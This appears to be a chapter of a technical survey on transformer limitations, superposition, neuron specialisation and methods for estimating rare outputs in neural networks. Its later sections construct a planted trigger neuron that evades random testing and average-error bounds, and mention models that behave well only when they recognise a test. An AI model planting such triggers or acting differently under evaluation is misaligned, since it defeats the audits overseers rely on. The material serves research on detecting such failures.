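If all scores lie between −A and A, no attention weight over n tokens can exceed about e^(2A)/n. With A = 1 and 1,000 tokens, that is 0.7 per cent. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, used this to bound how much changing one token can affect the output, which the network computes from the last token's state. After one attention layer, the changed token's own state may be completely different, but every other state has changed only by an amount of order 1/n. In the next layer, the one large change gets a small weight and the other changes are already small, so their weighted average is again of order 1/n. Further layers increase the constant in front of 1/n, but the change stays of order 1/n. If the constant is 10, changing one of 1,000 tokens moves the output by at most 0.01.

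On long strings, the network therefore gives almost the same output for odd and even parity. Hahn proved that its loss on parity approaches the level of guessing as n grows. On a task with two kinds of nested brackets, its loss stays above the best possible value by a fixed amount. The proof assumes that the weights and the number of layers are the same at every length, and that the scores and the slope of each component stay within fixed limits. Hahn pointed out that for any maximum length, some transformer gets every answer right, so the result may not limit practical systems.

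The theorem is about confidence, and a network can be right with very little of it. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022), two mathematically minded constructions make this concrete, one of them a two-layer transformer that computes parity for strings of every length. Its first attention layer averages the bits, which gives the share k/n of 1s. A small feed-forward network then marks the token at position k, and the second attention layer checks whether the mark is at an odd or an even position. For even n, the final score has the size

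2 tanh(c) / n²

where c is a constant of the construction, and the score is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the network gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.5000004. Always picking the more probable answer gives perfect accuracy, provided that the arithmetic is precise enough. Drawing the answer at random according to these probabilities is no better than tossing a coin.

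### Why transformers struggle to learn parity

In fully connected networks, the hard part of learning parity is finding the relevant bits, but transformers have trouble even when every bit is relevant. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this with average sensitivity, the average number of bits in an input that would change the answer if flipped one at a time. For strings of 100 bits, it is 100 for parity, about 8 for a majority vote and 1 for reporting the first bit.

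To be very sensitive on long inputs, a transformer has to amplify tiny differences between averages. Layer normalisation can do this, because it divides a state by the spread of its own entries. If the entries vary by only about 0.001, it multiplies them by about 1,000. Hahn and Rofin proved that the average squared amplification, times a constant that depends on the weights, must be at least roughly

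average sensitivity / √(n log n)

For parity this grows almost like √n, so longer strings need larger weights or more amplification.

Amplification also magnifies small errors in the weights. Suppose that a transformer with sufficiently wide layers computes parity, with answers written as +1 and −1, and that every weight then changes by a tiny random amount. Hahn and Rofin proved that on long enough strings, the average squared change in the output is at least about 1, so the network becomes about as inaccurate as one that always answers 0, or worse. Correct solutions therefore occupy very narrow regions of weight space. Random starting weights almost never fall inside one, and a solution that is very slightly off may work at the training length but fail on longer strings.

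Hahn and Rofin tested this on strings of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, the damage from small random changes to the weights grew steadily with length. For three less sensitive functions, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. In runs with 25 bits, the weights became fragile just as the loss fell to zero. The theorems describe the limit of very long inputs and cover only transformers in which every token attends to every other. They describe the shape of the loss around a solution, which makes slow learning plausible but doesn't prove it.

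### Rare failures in flip-flop memory

The flip-flop task should be easier, since each answer depends on a single write command and a two-layer transformer can in principle solve it. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, tested whether training finds a reliable solution. Each sequence contained 256 commands, each followed by a bit. On average, 10 per cent of the commands were writes, 10 per cent reads and 80 per cent "ignore" commands, whose bits were random distractors. The standard model had six layers and 19 million weights.

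Nearly all the trained models made no mistakes on 1,000 new sequences of the same kind, which contained 26,508 reads. Liu and colleagues then changed only the mix of commands. "Ignore" commands made up 98 per cent of a "sparse" test and 10 per cent of a "dense" test, each with about 350,000 reads. The transformers made scattered errors on these tests, and the error rate varied widely between random starts and between points in the same training run. A small LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 133,000 weights and a twentieth of the training steps, made no errors in any of 100 runs.

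The ordinary test missed the problem because it rarely required the model to remember a bit over a long gap. For a read late in an ordinary sequence, the chance that none of the previous 100 commands was a write is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000, so the test would contain less than one such read on average. In the sparse test, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. A perfect score on the ordinary test is therefore almost no evidence that the model can remember a bit over long gaps.

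Liu and colleagues trained more than 10,000 transformers while looking for ways to reduce errors. Randomly deleting half of the embedding entries during training reduced errors on sparse sequences about a hundredfold, and penalizing spread-out attention reduced errors about tenfold, but neither method eliminated them. Adding sparse and dense sequences to the training data worked best by a wide margin, and 6 of 25 models trained this way made no detected errors. However, developers can only do this if they know which rare cases to add.

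Spread-out attention can't explain all the errors. In the dense test, the last write was usually close by, but the transformers still made mistakes. Some models trained to focus their attention focused it on the wrong write command.

### Attention on longer inputs

How far attention must spread depends on the gap δ between the highest and lowest scores. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that if a transformer has a finite vocabulary and continuous components, this gap has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the input. The largest weight that any token can get is then

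e^δ / (e^δ + n − 1)

which goes to zero as n grows. They measured the gap in Gemma 2B, a small language model, while it read a code file of about 4,000 tokens. Across its attention heads δ averaged 5.7, and the highest value was 14.8.

| Gap between scores | Largest possible weight, 4,000 tokens | Largest possible weight, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | 7% | 0.03% |
| 14.8 | 99.9% | 73% |

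An average head in this model can't single out one token in a file of moderate length, but the model's sharpest head can do so in a very long one. The larger Gemma 7B had a head with a gap of 32.7, which is enough for any practical length. The theorem holds for every head but has no practical effect on the sharpest ones.

Veličković and colleagues also trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6 per cent on 16 items, 89.7 per cent on 128, 53.8 per cent on 1,024 and 12.4 per cent on 16,384. Part of this decline occurs because the two largest items lie closer together in a bigger set, rather than because attention spreads out. When the researchers automatically sharpened attention that was too spread out, accuracy on 1,024 items rose only to 57.7 per cent. Sharper attention doesn't help if the wrong item has the highest score. *SSA* (2025)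 describes a related failure, in which inputs of large magnitude make attention collapse onto a single token, whether or not it is relevant.

### Similar sequences with different continuations

Hahn's argument doesn't apply directly to most language models, because their tokens can't attend to later ones, so early tokens have more influence. The first token, for example, can make up half of the average that the second token receives. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for these models. For any tolerance ε there is a fraction δ > 0, the same at every input length, such that changing at most that fraction of the tokens changes the output probabilities by at most ε. The result requires that the last token stay the same and that the numbers encoding positions stay within fixed limits.

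This restricts which patterns one model can learn. Suppose a model predicts 0 by a clear margin after a long string of 0s, and changing 1 per cent of the tokens does not overturn this prediction. If every 200th symbol is a 1 instead, only 0.5 per cent of the tokens differ, so on long strings the model keeps predicting 0 and misses every 1. Pasten and colleagues call this isolation. It implies that no single transformer of this kind can learn all repeating patterns with a clear margin, though for any finite list of them some transformer can.

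They looked for the effect in existing models. When they changed one symbol in a string of 190 zeros, no model changed its prediction, but this is weak evidence because 0 is still a sensible guess. They also tested 100 Python functions, each in a valid version and a version with a syntax error caused by changing one token. Llama 3 8B responded to the difference in 21 per cent of cases and phi-4 in none. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family responded more often than smaller ones, so the failure may be partly due to limited ability. All of these models are small and date from 2025 or earlier, and the theorem doesn't give the size of δ for any of them.

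### Ways around the theorems

One remedy is to scale the attention scores with log n, where n is the number of tokens, as Qwen and other systems for long texts do. This removes the assumption that scores stay within fixed limits. If the right token's score exceeds all others by 2 log n, its weight is n²/(n² + n − 1), which is 99.9 per cent for 1,000 tokens and approaches 1 as the text grows. Chiang and Cholak found that this scaling helped transformers report the first bit of longer strings and improved machine translation of longer texts. Pasten and colleagues found that it made language models markedly more sensitive to small changes. The scaling is less useful for parity, which depends on every token. Hahn and Rofin showed that parity solutions stay fragile even with it, at least if only the first layer uses it.

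Layer normalisation allows slopes to be unlimited. It can enlarge the parity network's tiny final score to full size, so the network can reach any desired level of confidence at any input length. This works only without the small constant that practical software adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, because that constant limits the slope again.

Models can also write down intermediate steps, which removes the assumption that the amount of computation is fixed. For parity, a model can write the running parity after each bit. Every new value depends only on the previous value and one new bit, so the sensitivity of a step doesn't grow with the length of the string. Hahn and Rofin proved the same for every finite automaton, and in their experiments small changes to the weights did little damage even on strings of about 300 bits. The number of steps has to grow with the input. Pasten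 and colleagues note that a fixed number wouldn't help, because extra layers could do the same work. Each step must also find the right bit in the text, so the model still needs sharp attention.

Writing a step also forces the model to choose a token, so the assumption of continuity no longer holds. If the model always picks the more probable token, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 for "odd" lead to different tokens, which give the next step clearly different inputs. Small errors then disappear at every step instead of adding up, but wrong choices remain. If each step independently has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong, a calculation of 1,000 steps has a 37 per cent chance of containing no mistake.

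### Damping errors inside a network

A network can do something similar to rounding without writing anything down. Take the clip function from the earlier XOR circuit, which two ReLU neurons can compute, and apply it as

clip(2x − ½)

This maps every x ≤ ¼ to exactly 0 and every x ≥ ¾ to exactly 1. The function is continuous, but a network that uses it can compute with exact bits as long as no signal falls between ¼ and ¾. Long inputs make this harder for attention because the two signals move closer together. If they differ by only 0.01, the function needs a slope of 100 to separate them by 1 again.

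Trained language models also seem to damp small disturbances. In 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel found plateaus in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, where slightly changing the activations (the numbers that the model's layers compute) hardly changed the output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), by Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues including Heimersheim, then described regions of this kind. Small changes to the activations have little effect on the output inside a region, but the output changes quickly at the boundary. The regions become more sharply defined as training continues and as models get larger. Similar prompts tend to share a region and lead to similar predictions.

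These regions resemble the attractors of a recurrent network, with layers in place of time steps. But a stable output doesn't prove that the network corrects errors, since later layers might ignore the disturbed directions. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) treats the plateaus in GPT-2 as only weak evidence of error correction.

### Boolean features that share dimensions

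Hänni and colleagues, including Vaintrob and Chan, show why a network might need such correction. They study computation in superposition, where features outnumber dimensions and interfere slightly with one another, as in Vaintrob's noise-removal example. Each feature is either on or off, and only a few are on at once.

Their basic task is to compute the AND of every pair of features. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and the obvious method uses one neuron for each. Their construction instead gives each neuron a random subset of the features. The neuron adds up the features in its subset, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it responds only if at least two are on. They average all the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B to find the AND of those two features.

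Suppose 10,000 neurons each read a random tenth of the features. About 100 neurons read both A and B. If only A and B are on, all 100 output 1, so their average is 1. If A and some third feature are on but B is off, about ten of the 100 also read the third feature and output 1, so the average is about 0.1. A threshold of ½ distinguishes the two cases. The same 10,000 neurons can be used for all 499,500 pairs of features, and the noise shrinks as the layer gets wider.

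In a deep network, the noise could grow from layer to layer. If every layer doubled an initial error of 0.001, the error would pass ½ after nine layers and the bits would be unreadable. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each computing layer with an error-correcting layer, which returns the same features with less noise. A network of width d can then run a circuit with very many layers and a width of about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 10,000, that would be about a million features.

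The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but Hänni and colleagues don't claim that training finds them. They also prove that one can read the AND of every pair from a wide enough layer with random weights. An auditor who can read a feature from a network's activations therefore can't conclude that the network uses it.

The guarantee for deep circuits covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that have few features on at once. Errors can occur on other inputs. In the example with 10,000 neurons, if A is on, B is off and ten other features are on, each of the 100 neurons reads on average one of those ten. The average response is then about 1, the same as if A and B were both on.

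## Do averages miss single neurons and rare inputs?

An average over many neurons can miss a circuit that depends on only a few of them, and an average over many inputs can miss behaviour that almost never occurs. This matters for safety because a single neuron that responds to one input in a million can cause harm. In some simple networks, theorists can now estimate how many neurons specialise. Methods related to mean-field theory can also estimate the probability of very rare outputs, but so far they work best in networks with random weights.

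### When a few neurons do all the work

A density can replace the list of neurons only if no single neuron has much effect on the output, so the mean-field description fails if a circuit depends on one neuron with very large weights. In a network of 10,000 neurons, removing that neuron would ruin the output but change the density by only 0.01 per cent.

The probability of such a neuron depends on the activation function. Suppose the output factor is 1/N, the weights have a standard normal prior and the output has to reach 1. If the activation function never exceeds 1, a neuron working alone needs an output weight of N, which has a probability of roughly e^(−N²/2). If all N neurons contribute equally, each needs an output weight of only about 1, and the probability is roughly e^(−N/2). For 1,000 neurons, the probability is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ for one neuron working alone and e⁻⁵⁰⁰ for all of them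 together. A ReLU neuron has no upper limit, so it can produce the output alone with input and output weights of √N each, at a probability of about e^(−N). Vaintrob and Hänni assume a bounded activation function in their learnability theorem, which makes lone neurons far too improbable to matter.

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, worked out roughly how many neurons specialise, meaning that they align with one feature of the data while the others keep their random prior distribution. In the simplest case, a two-layer network with a bounded activation function and the output factor 1/√N has d inputs, and the correct answer is a cubic function of one weighted sum of them. If M neurons specialise in that sum, the network pays for it in two ways:

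- A neuron with random input weights is very unlikely to point in one particular direction. Aligning it costs about d in log-probability, so M neurons cost Md.
- The M neurons have to produce the whole output. The fewer there are, the larger their output weights must be, which costs about N/M.

The total, Md + N/M, is lowest at M = √(N/d). For 40 inputs and 4,000 neurons, ignoring constants, the costs are:

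| Specialised neurons | Cost of aligning them | Cost of their output weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4,000 | 4,040 |
| 10 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 40 | 4,040 |

About ten neurons therefore perform the computation, and the other 3,990 look random. The specialised share is 1/√(Nd), which shrinks to zero as the network gets wider, so a density for the infinite network would not show these neurons. For the lazy solution, in which no neuron specialises, the quantity being minimised is about d³, or 64,000. This is the lowest value of any solution only when N exceeds about d⁵, which is 100 million neurons here.

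The total log-probability penalty also shows how the number of training examples needed grows, because each example can shift the log-probability by only a limited amount. If width grows in proportion to d, the specialised network needs examples in proportion to d, while a lazy network needs about d³.

Rubin and colleagues tested this by training 300 networks at each setting with noisy gradient descent, using 40 inputs and 1,600 examples. They counted a neuron as specialised if its overlap with the feature was more than three standard deviations from zero under the prior. The count grew in proportion to √(N/d), as predicted.

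With the output factor 1/N, the same calculation gives N/√d specialised neurons. For d = 40 inputs, that is about 16 per cent of the neurons at any width, a fraction that a density can represent. The scaling therefore determines whether a sizeable share of the neurons specialise or only a few.

Other experiments trained ReLU networks on a discrete task, the XOR of two bits in a longer string, with a little noise added to each bit. One ReLU neuron with weights √10 ≈ 3.2 times as large can replace ten specialised ones without changing the sum of squared weights, so the scaling argument alone does not determine whether many small specialised neurons or a few large ones will appear. In practice, the number of specialised neurons stayed small while their size grew with width as (N/d)^(1/4). A mean-field description requires a wider network to have more copies of the important neurons, which did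 not happen for this task.

Width can even change which layer of a network specialises. In networks with two hidden layers, a narrow first layer contained neurons that specialised in the relevant weighted sum. As the first layer got wider, its neurons returned to their random distribution and neurons in the second layer specialised instead, as the scaling argument predicted. An auditor who assumed that a narrow network used the same mechanism as a very wide one would therefore have looked in the wrong layer.

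The argument predicts how these numbers grow, but not their exact values. It also covers only patterns that a theorist has thought to include, so it can't reveal an unexpected mechanism. Rubin and colleagues applied it to Bayesian posteriors and have not yet extended it to superposition or to the course of training.

### Corrections for finite width

Theorists can also start from the infinite network and add corrections in powers of 1/N. For example, take

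f = (a₁w₁ + … + a_N w_N) / √N

where all the weights are independent standard normal variables. At infinite width, f has a Gaussian distribution, and the average of f⁴ is 3. At finite width, the average is exactly 3 + 6/N, or 3.06 with 100 neurons. The correction shows that large outputs are slightly more common than the Gaussian predicts. Similar corrections restore the random variation and the drift during training that the neural tangent kernel loses at infinite width, and so bring back a little feature learning.

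Corrections in powers of 1/N do not produce a specialised neuron, because they describe small departures from a single solution. In the theory of modular addition described earlier, neurons that have learned a wave are in a different valley from those that have not, and small departures from one valley never reach the other. Mathematically, a quantity such as e^(−N) shrinks faster than any power of 1/N as N grows, so every term of its expansion in 1/N is zero. A theorist has to include the specialised neurons in the starting solution, as Rubin and colleagues do with their candidate patterns, and can then calculate corrections around it.

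### A trigger in one input out of a million

Suppose that a network reads 20 bits, written as +1 or −1, and gives the right answer, +1 or −1, on every string. Choose one string t whose correct answer is +1, and add a single neuron to the network:

−2 · ReLU(t·x − 19)

On the string t, the sum t·x is 20, so the neuron adds −2 and the answer changes from +1 to −1. On every other string, t·x is at most 18 and the neuron adds nothing. The squared error is 4 on one input in 2²⁰ and 0 on the rest, so the mean squared error is

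4 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0000038

This network satisfies a guarantee that the mean squared error is below 0.00001. Testing it on 65,536 random strings would find the trigger only about 6 per cent of the time.

The Bayesian posterior offers little more protection. In the mean-field example from an earlier section, the data multiplied a network's probability by e^(−βL), with β = 0.75N. For 10,000 neurons, an error L of 0.0000038 reduces the probability by only 3 per cent. The trigger is improbable mainly because the prior makes a neuron tuned to exactly this string very unlikely. But the prior gives no protection if someone plants the trigger on purpose.

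A small enough bound on the average error would rule out any mistake. For 50-bit strings, the bound would have to be below 4/2⁵⁰, or about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Learning theory rarely gives bounds this small for realistic amounts of data.

Vaintrob and Hänni's sampling construction does not rule out the trigger either. It produces a small network that matches the infinite one on every input, including any that the infinite network gets wrong. Adding the trigger neuron to the small network gives another network with almost the same size and average error, and the construction does not cover that network. To certify a trained network, someone would have to prove that the network itself matches the infinite one on every input and that the infinite network is always right.

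### Estimating what random tests can't reach

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, is working on a way to estimate how often a network does something harmful, even if the behaviour is too rare to appear in tests. Wu and Hilton (2024) called this low probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They studied trained transformers with one, two and four layers, and asked how often a given token would be the model's top prediction on random input. They drew the inputs from eight sources, such as random English words or pieces of Python code, and chose each token independently.

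To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source. They then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model runs. Ordinary sampling would usually return zero for all of these tokens.

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution in which the event is more common, and corrects for the difference. Suppose the event has a probability of one in a million, and the new distribution makes each input that causes it 1,000 times as likely. In 65,536 runs, the event occurs about 66 times on average instead of 0.07, and each occurrence is weighted by 1/1,000. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find the tokens that made the target output more likely.

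The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal responses and extends it to unobserved cases. The better version split the final response to each input into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then turned 65,536 real responses into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This is a distributional model of one network, and its accuracy depends on whether the two parts are independent.

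Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − log(p/q) − 1

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores only 1.4. Importance sampling did best, and the method of recombining responses also beat ordinary sampling. A simple Gaussian fit barely did.

Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Nobody can practically find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the function as random makes it easy to estimate that output's probability. They therefore still want better methods that work from a model's internal responses. Their experiments covered only single-token outputs, while the behaviour that worries safety researchers usually involves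 long texts or sequences of actions.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a new family of scoring rules for estimates of rare-event probabilities, because an underestimate can lead an auditor to miss a real failure and an overestimate can waste the auditor's time. It also describes a method that divides a rare event into stages. If a tenth of inputs reach the first stage, and a tenth of those that reach each stage go on to the next, one input in a million reaches the sixth.

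### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* turned this aim into a general conjecture, the matching sampling principle. In the conjecture, an algorithm receives a network's weights and an explanation of their structure that is no longer than the weights, up to a constant factor. The algorithm must estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling would in the same computing time. For example, if it has time for 10,000 runs of the network, its squared error must be at most about 1/10,000 of the output's variance.

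It also has to be "mechanistic", which means deducing the average from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose the structure gives reason to expect an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tested. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic algorithm would adjust its estimate only for those 100 inputs, because it has found no reason for the others to behave the same way.

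As stated so far, the conjecture has a loophole, since the explanation could contain the answer. The full version therefore has the algorithm answer a question chosen at random from a set too large for the explanation to list every answer. Another version requires a second algorithm to build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. The explanation doesn't have to make sense to people.

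Knowing the structure of a rare event can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate its probability. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples in total, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. But if the conditions in fact always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An algorithm that relies on an explanation of the structure can therefore be badly wrong if the explanation leaves out a single important dependence.

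The principle is unproven, and "mechanistic" has no formal definition yet. The Alignment Research Center has worked mainly on special cases, some of them discrete. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, one of its papers, estimates the number of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula, a list of clauses that each require at least one of three statements about the variables to be true. Each clause rules out an eighth of the possible assignments, so treating the clauses as independent gives 2²⁰ × (7/8)⁶⁰ ≈ 348 solutions for 20 variables and 60 clauses. The Center's method adds one clause at a time and keeps the information most likely to affect the final count. It matched sampling up to logarithmic factors on this task, but a related method did worse than sampling on another discrete problem, the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s.

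### Passing cumulants through the layers

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested the principle on fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. They track the cumulants of the network's responses from layer to layer instead of running the network. The first cumulant is the mean, the second cumulants are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a Gaussian distribution.

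If a ReLU neuron's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, its output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds up 100 such outputs, 60 with a weight of 0.1 and 40 with a weight of −0.1. If the outputs are uncorrelated, the sum has a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.34. The sum is nearly Gaussian because it has many small terms, so one can repeat the calculation for the next layer. Higher cumulants correct for the remaining correlations and departures from a Gaussian.

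Mean-field theory also replaces many small contributions with a few statistics. But most results in infinite-width theory average over random weights for a fixed input. Wu and colleagues instead average over inputs with the weights fixed, so their result describes one particular network, as a safety audit requires.

In a wide enough network of width n, finite-width corrections that track cumulants up to order K give a mean squared error of about 1/n^K. The calculation has to treat each neuron's own distribution separately, because a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself but only weakly correlated with other neurons. When Wu and colleagues ignored this, the error stopped shrinking as width increased.

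For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the best version of the method provably needs about n times less computation than sampling. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

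The advantage was especially large for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Their typical error was below 30 per cent even for probabilities around one in 570,000. At such low probabilities, ordinary sampling with the same computation would almost always have returned an estimate of zero.

We can try the simplest version on the trigger neuron above. Its input t·x is a sum of 20 random bits, so it has mean 0 and variance 20. A Gaussian with this mean and variance exceeds 19 about once in 93,000 inputs, while the true rate is once in 1,048,576. The estimate is eleven times too high, but it shows from the weights alone that the neuron sometimes responds. A trigger that depends on several layers could be much harder to detect this way.

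Trained networks are harder because the method keeps only low-order cumulants, and training can make a few particular high-order ones important. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests giving the algorithm "advice" about which cumulants to track and updating that advice after every training step, but nobody has shown how to do this in general. If this worked, developers could train a network to reduce the estimated probability of a dangerous event that never occurred in the training data. As a first test, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 by lowering an estimated loss. The smaller network learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

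### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small recurrent networks and transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. The networks its researchers have studied most receive a list of continuous values and must output a discrete answer, the position of the second-largest value.

The smallest of these networks has 10 weights and reads two numbers. Because the graph of a ReLU is made of straight pieces, the researchers could divide the plane of possible inputs into a few regions and check each one. They used the weights to calculate an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. They more or less understand another network with 32 weights, but not one with 432 weights and 16 neurons. That network reads ten numbers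 and is right 95.3 per cent of the time.

In that network they found a pair of neurons, p and q, that together keep track of the largest number so far. When a new number x arrives, the pair changes approximately as follows:

p → ReLU(p + q)

q → ReLU(x − p − q)

As the numbers 1, 3 and 2 arrive in turn, the pair (p, q) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then (1, 2), then (3, 0), and the sum p + q is always the largest number so far. Each neuron has its own role, so an average over all 16 would hide the mechanism. The researchers explained five of the neurons this way, but most of the other 11 have denser connections. They also have no method that estimates the network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. The Alignment Research Center would consider such a method for this network a major breakthrough.

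### Which safety questions averages can answer

Whether a distributional model is enough depends on who or what chooses the inputs and whether the question is about one network or many.

| Safety question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Do networks trained in this way usually learn a certain mechanism? | A theory of typical networks, if it allows for specialised neurons |
| How often will this network fail on ordinary requests? | Random tests, or a distributional model of its responses |
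| How often will it fail if failures are too rare to show up in tests? | Low probability estimation, given a realistic input distribution |
| Does it contain a harmful circuit that similar networks lack? | An analysis of its own weights |
| Can an attacker find an input that makes it fail? | A search for such inputs or, to rule them out, a worst-case proof |

Even a perfect estimate of an average probability doesn't protect against an attacker who knows the trigger. If the trigger is a string of 128 random bits, a random input matches it with probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so the model would practically never fail by accident. The attacker could still make it fail every time by entering the string.

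Wu and Hilton suggest using an input distribution broad enough to give every possible real input at least a small probability, and checking whether the model would ever do something catastrophic on any input from it. This could also catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. But the estimate would have to distinguish a probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁹ from zero, and their experiments went down only to one in a billion.
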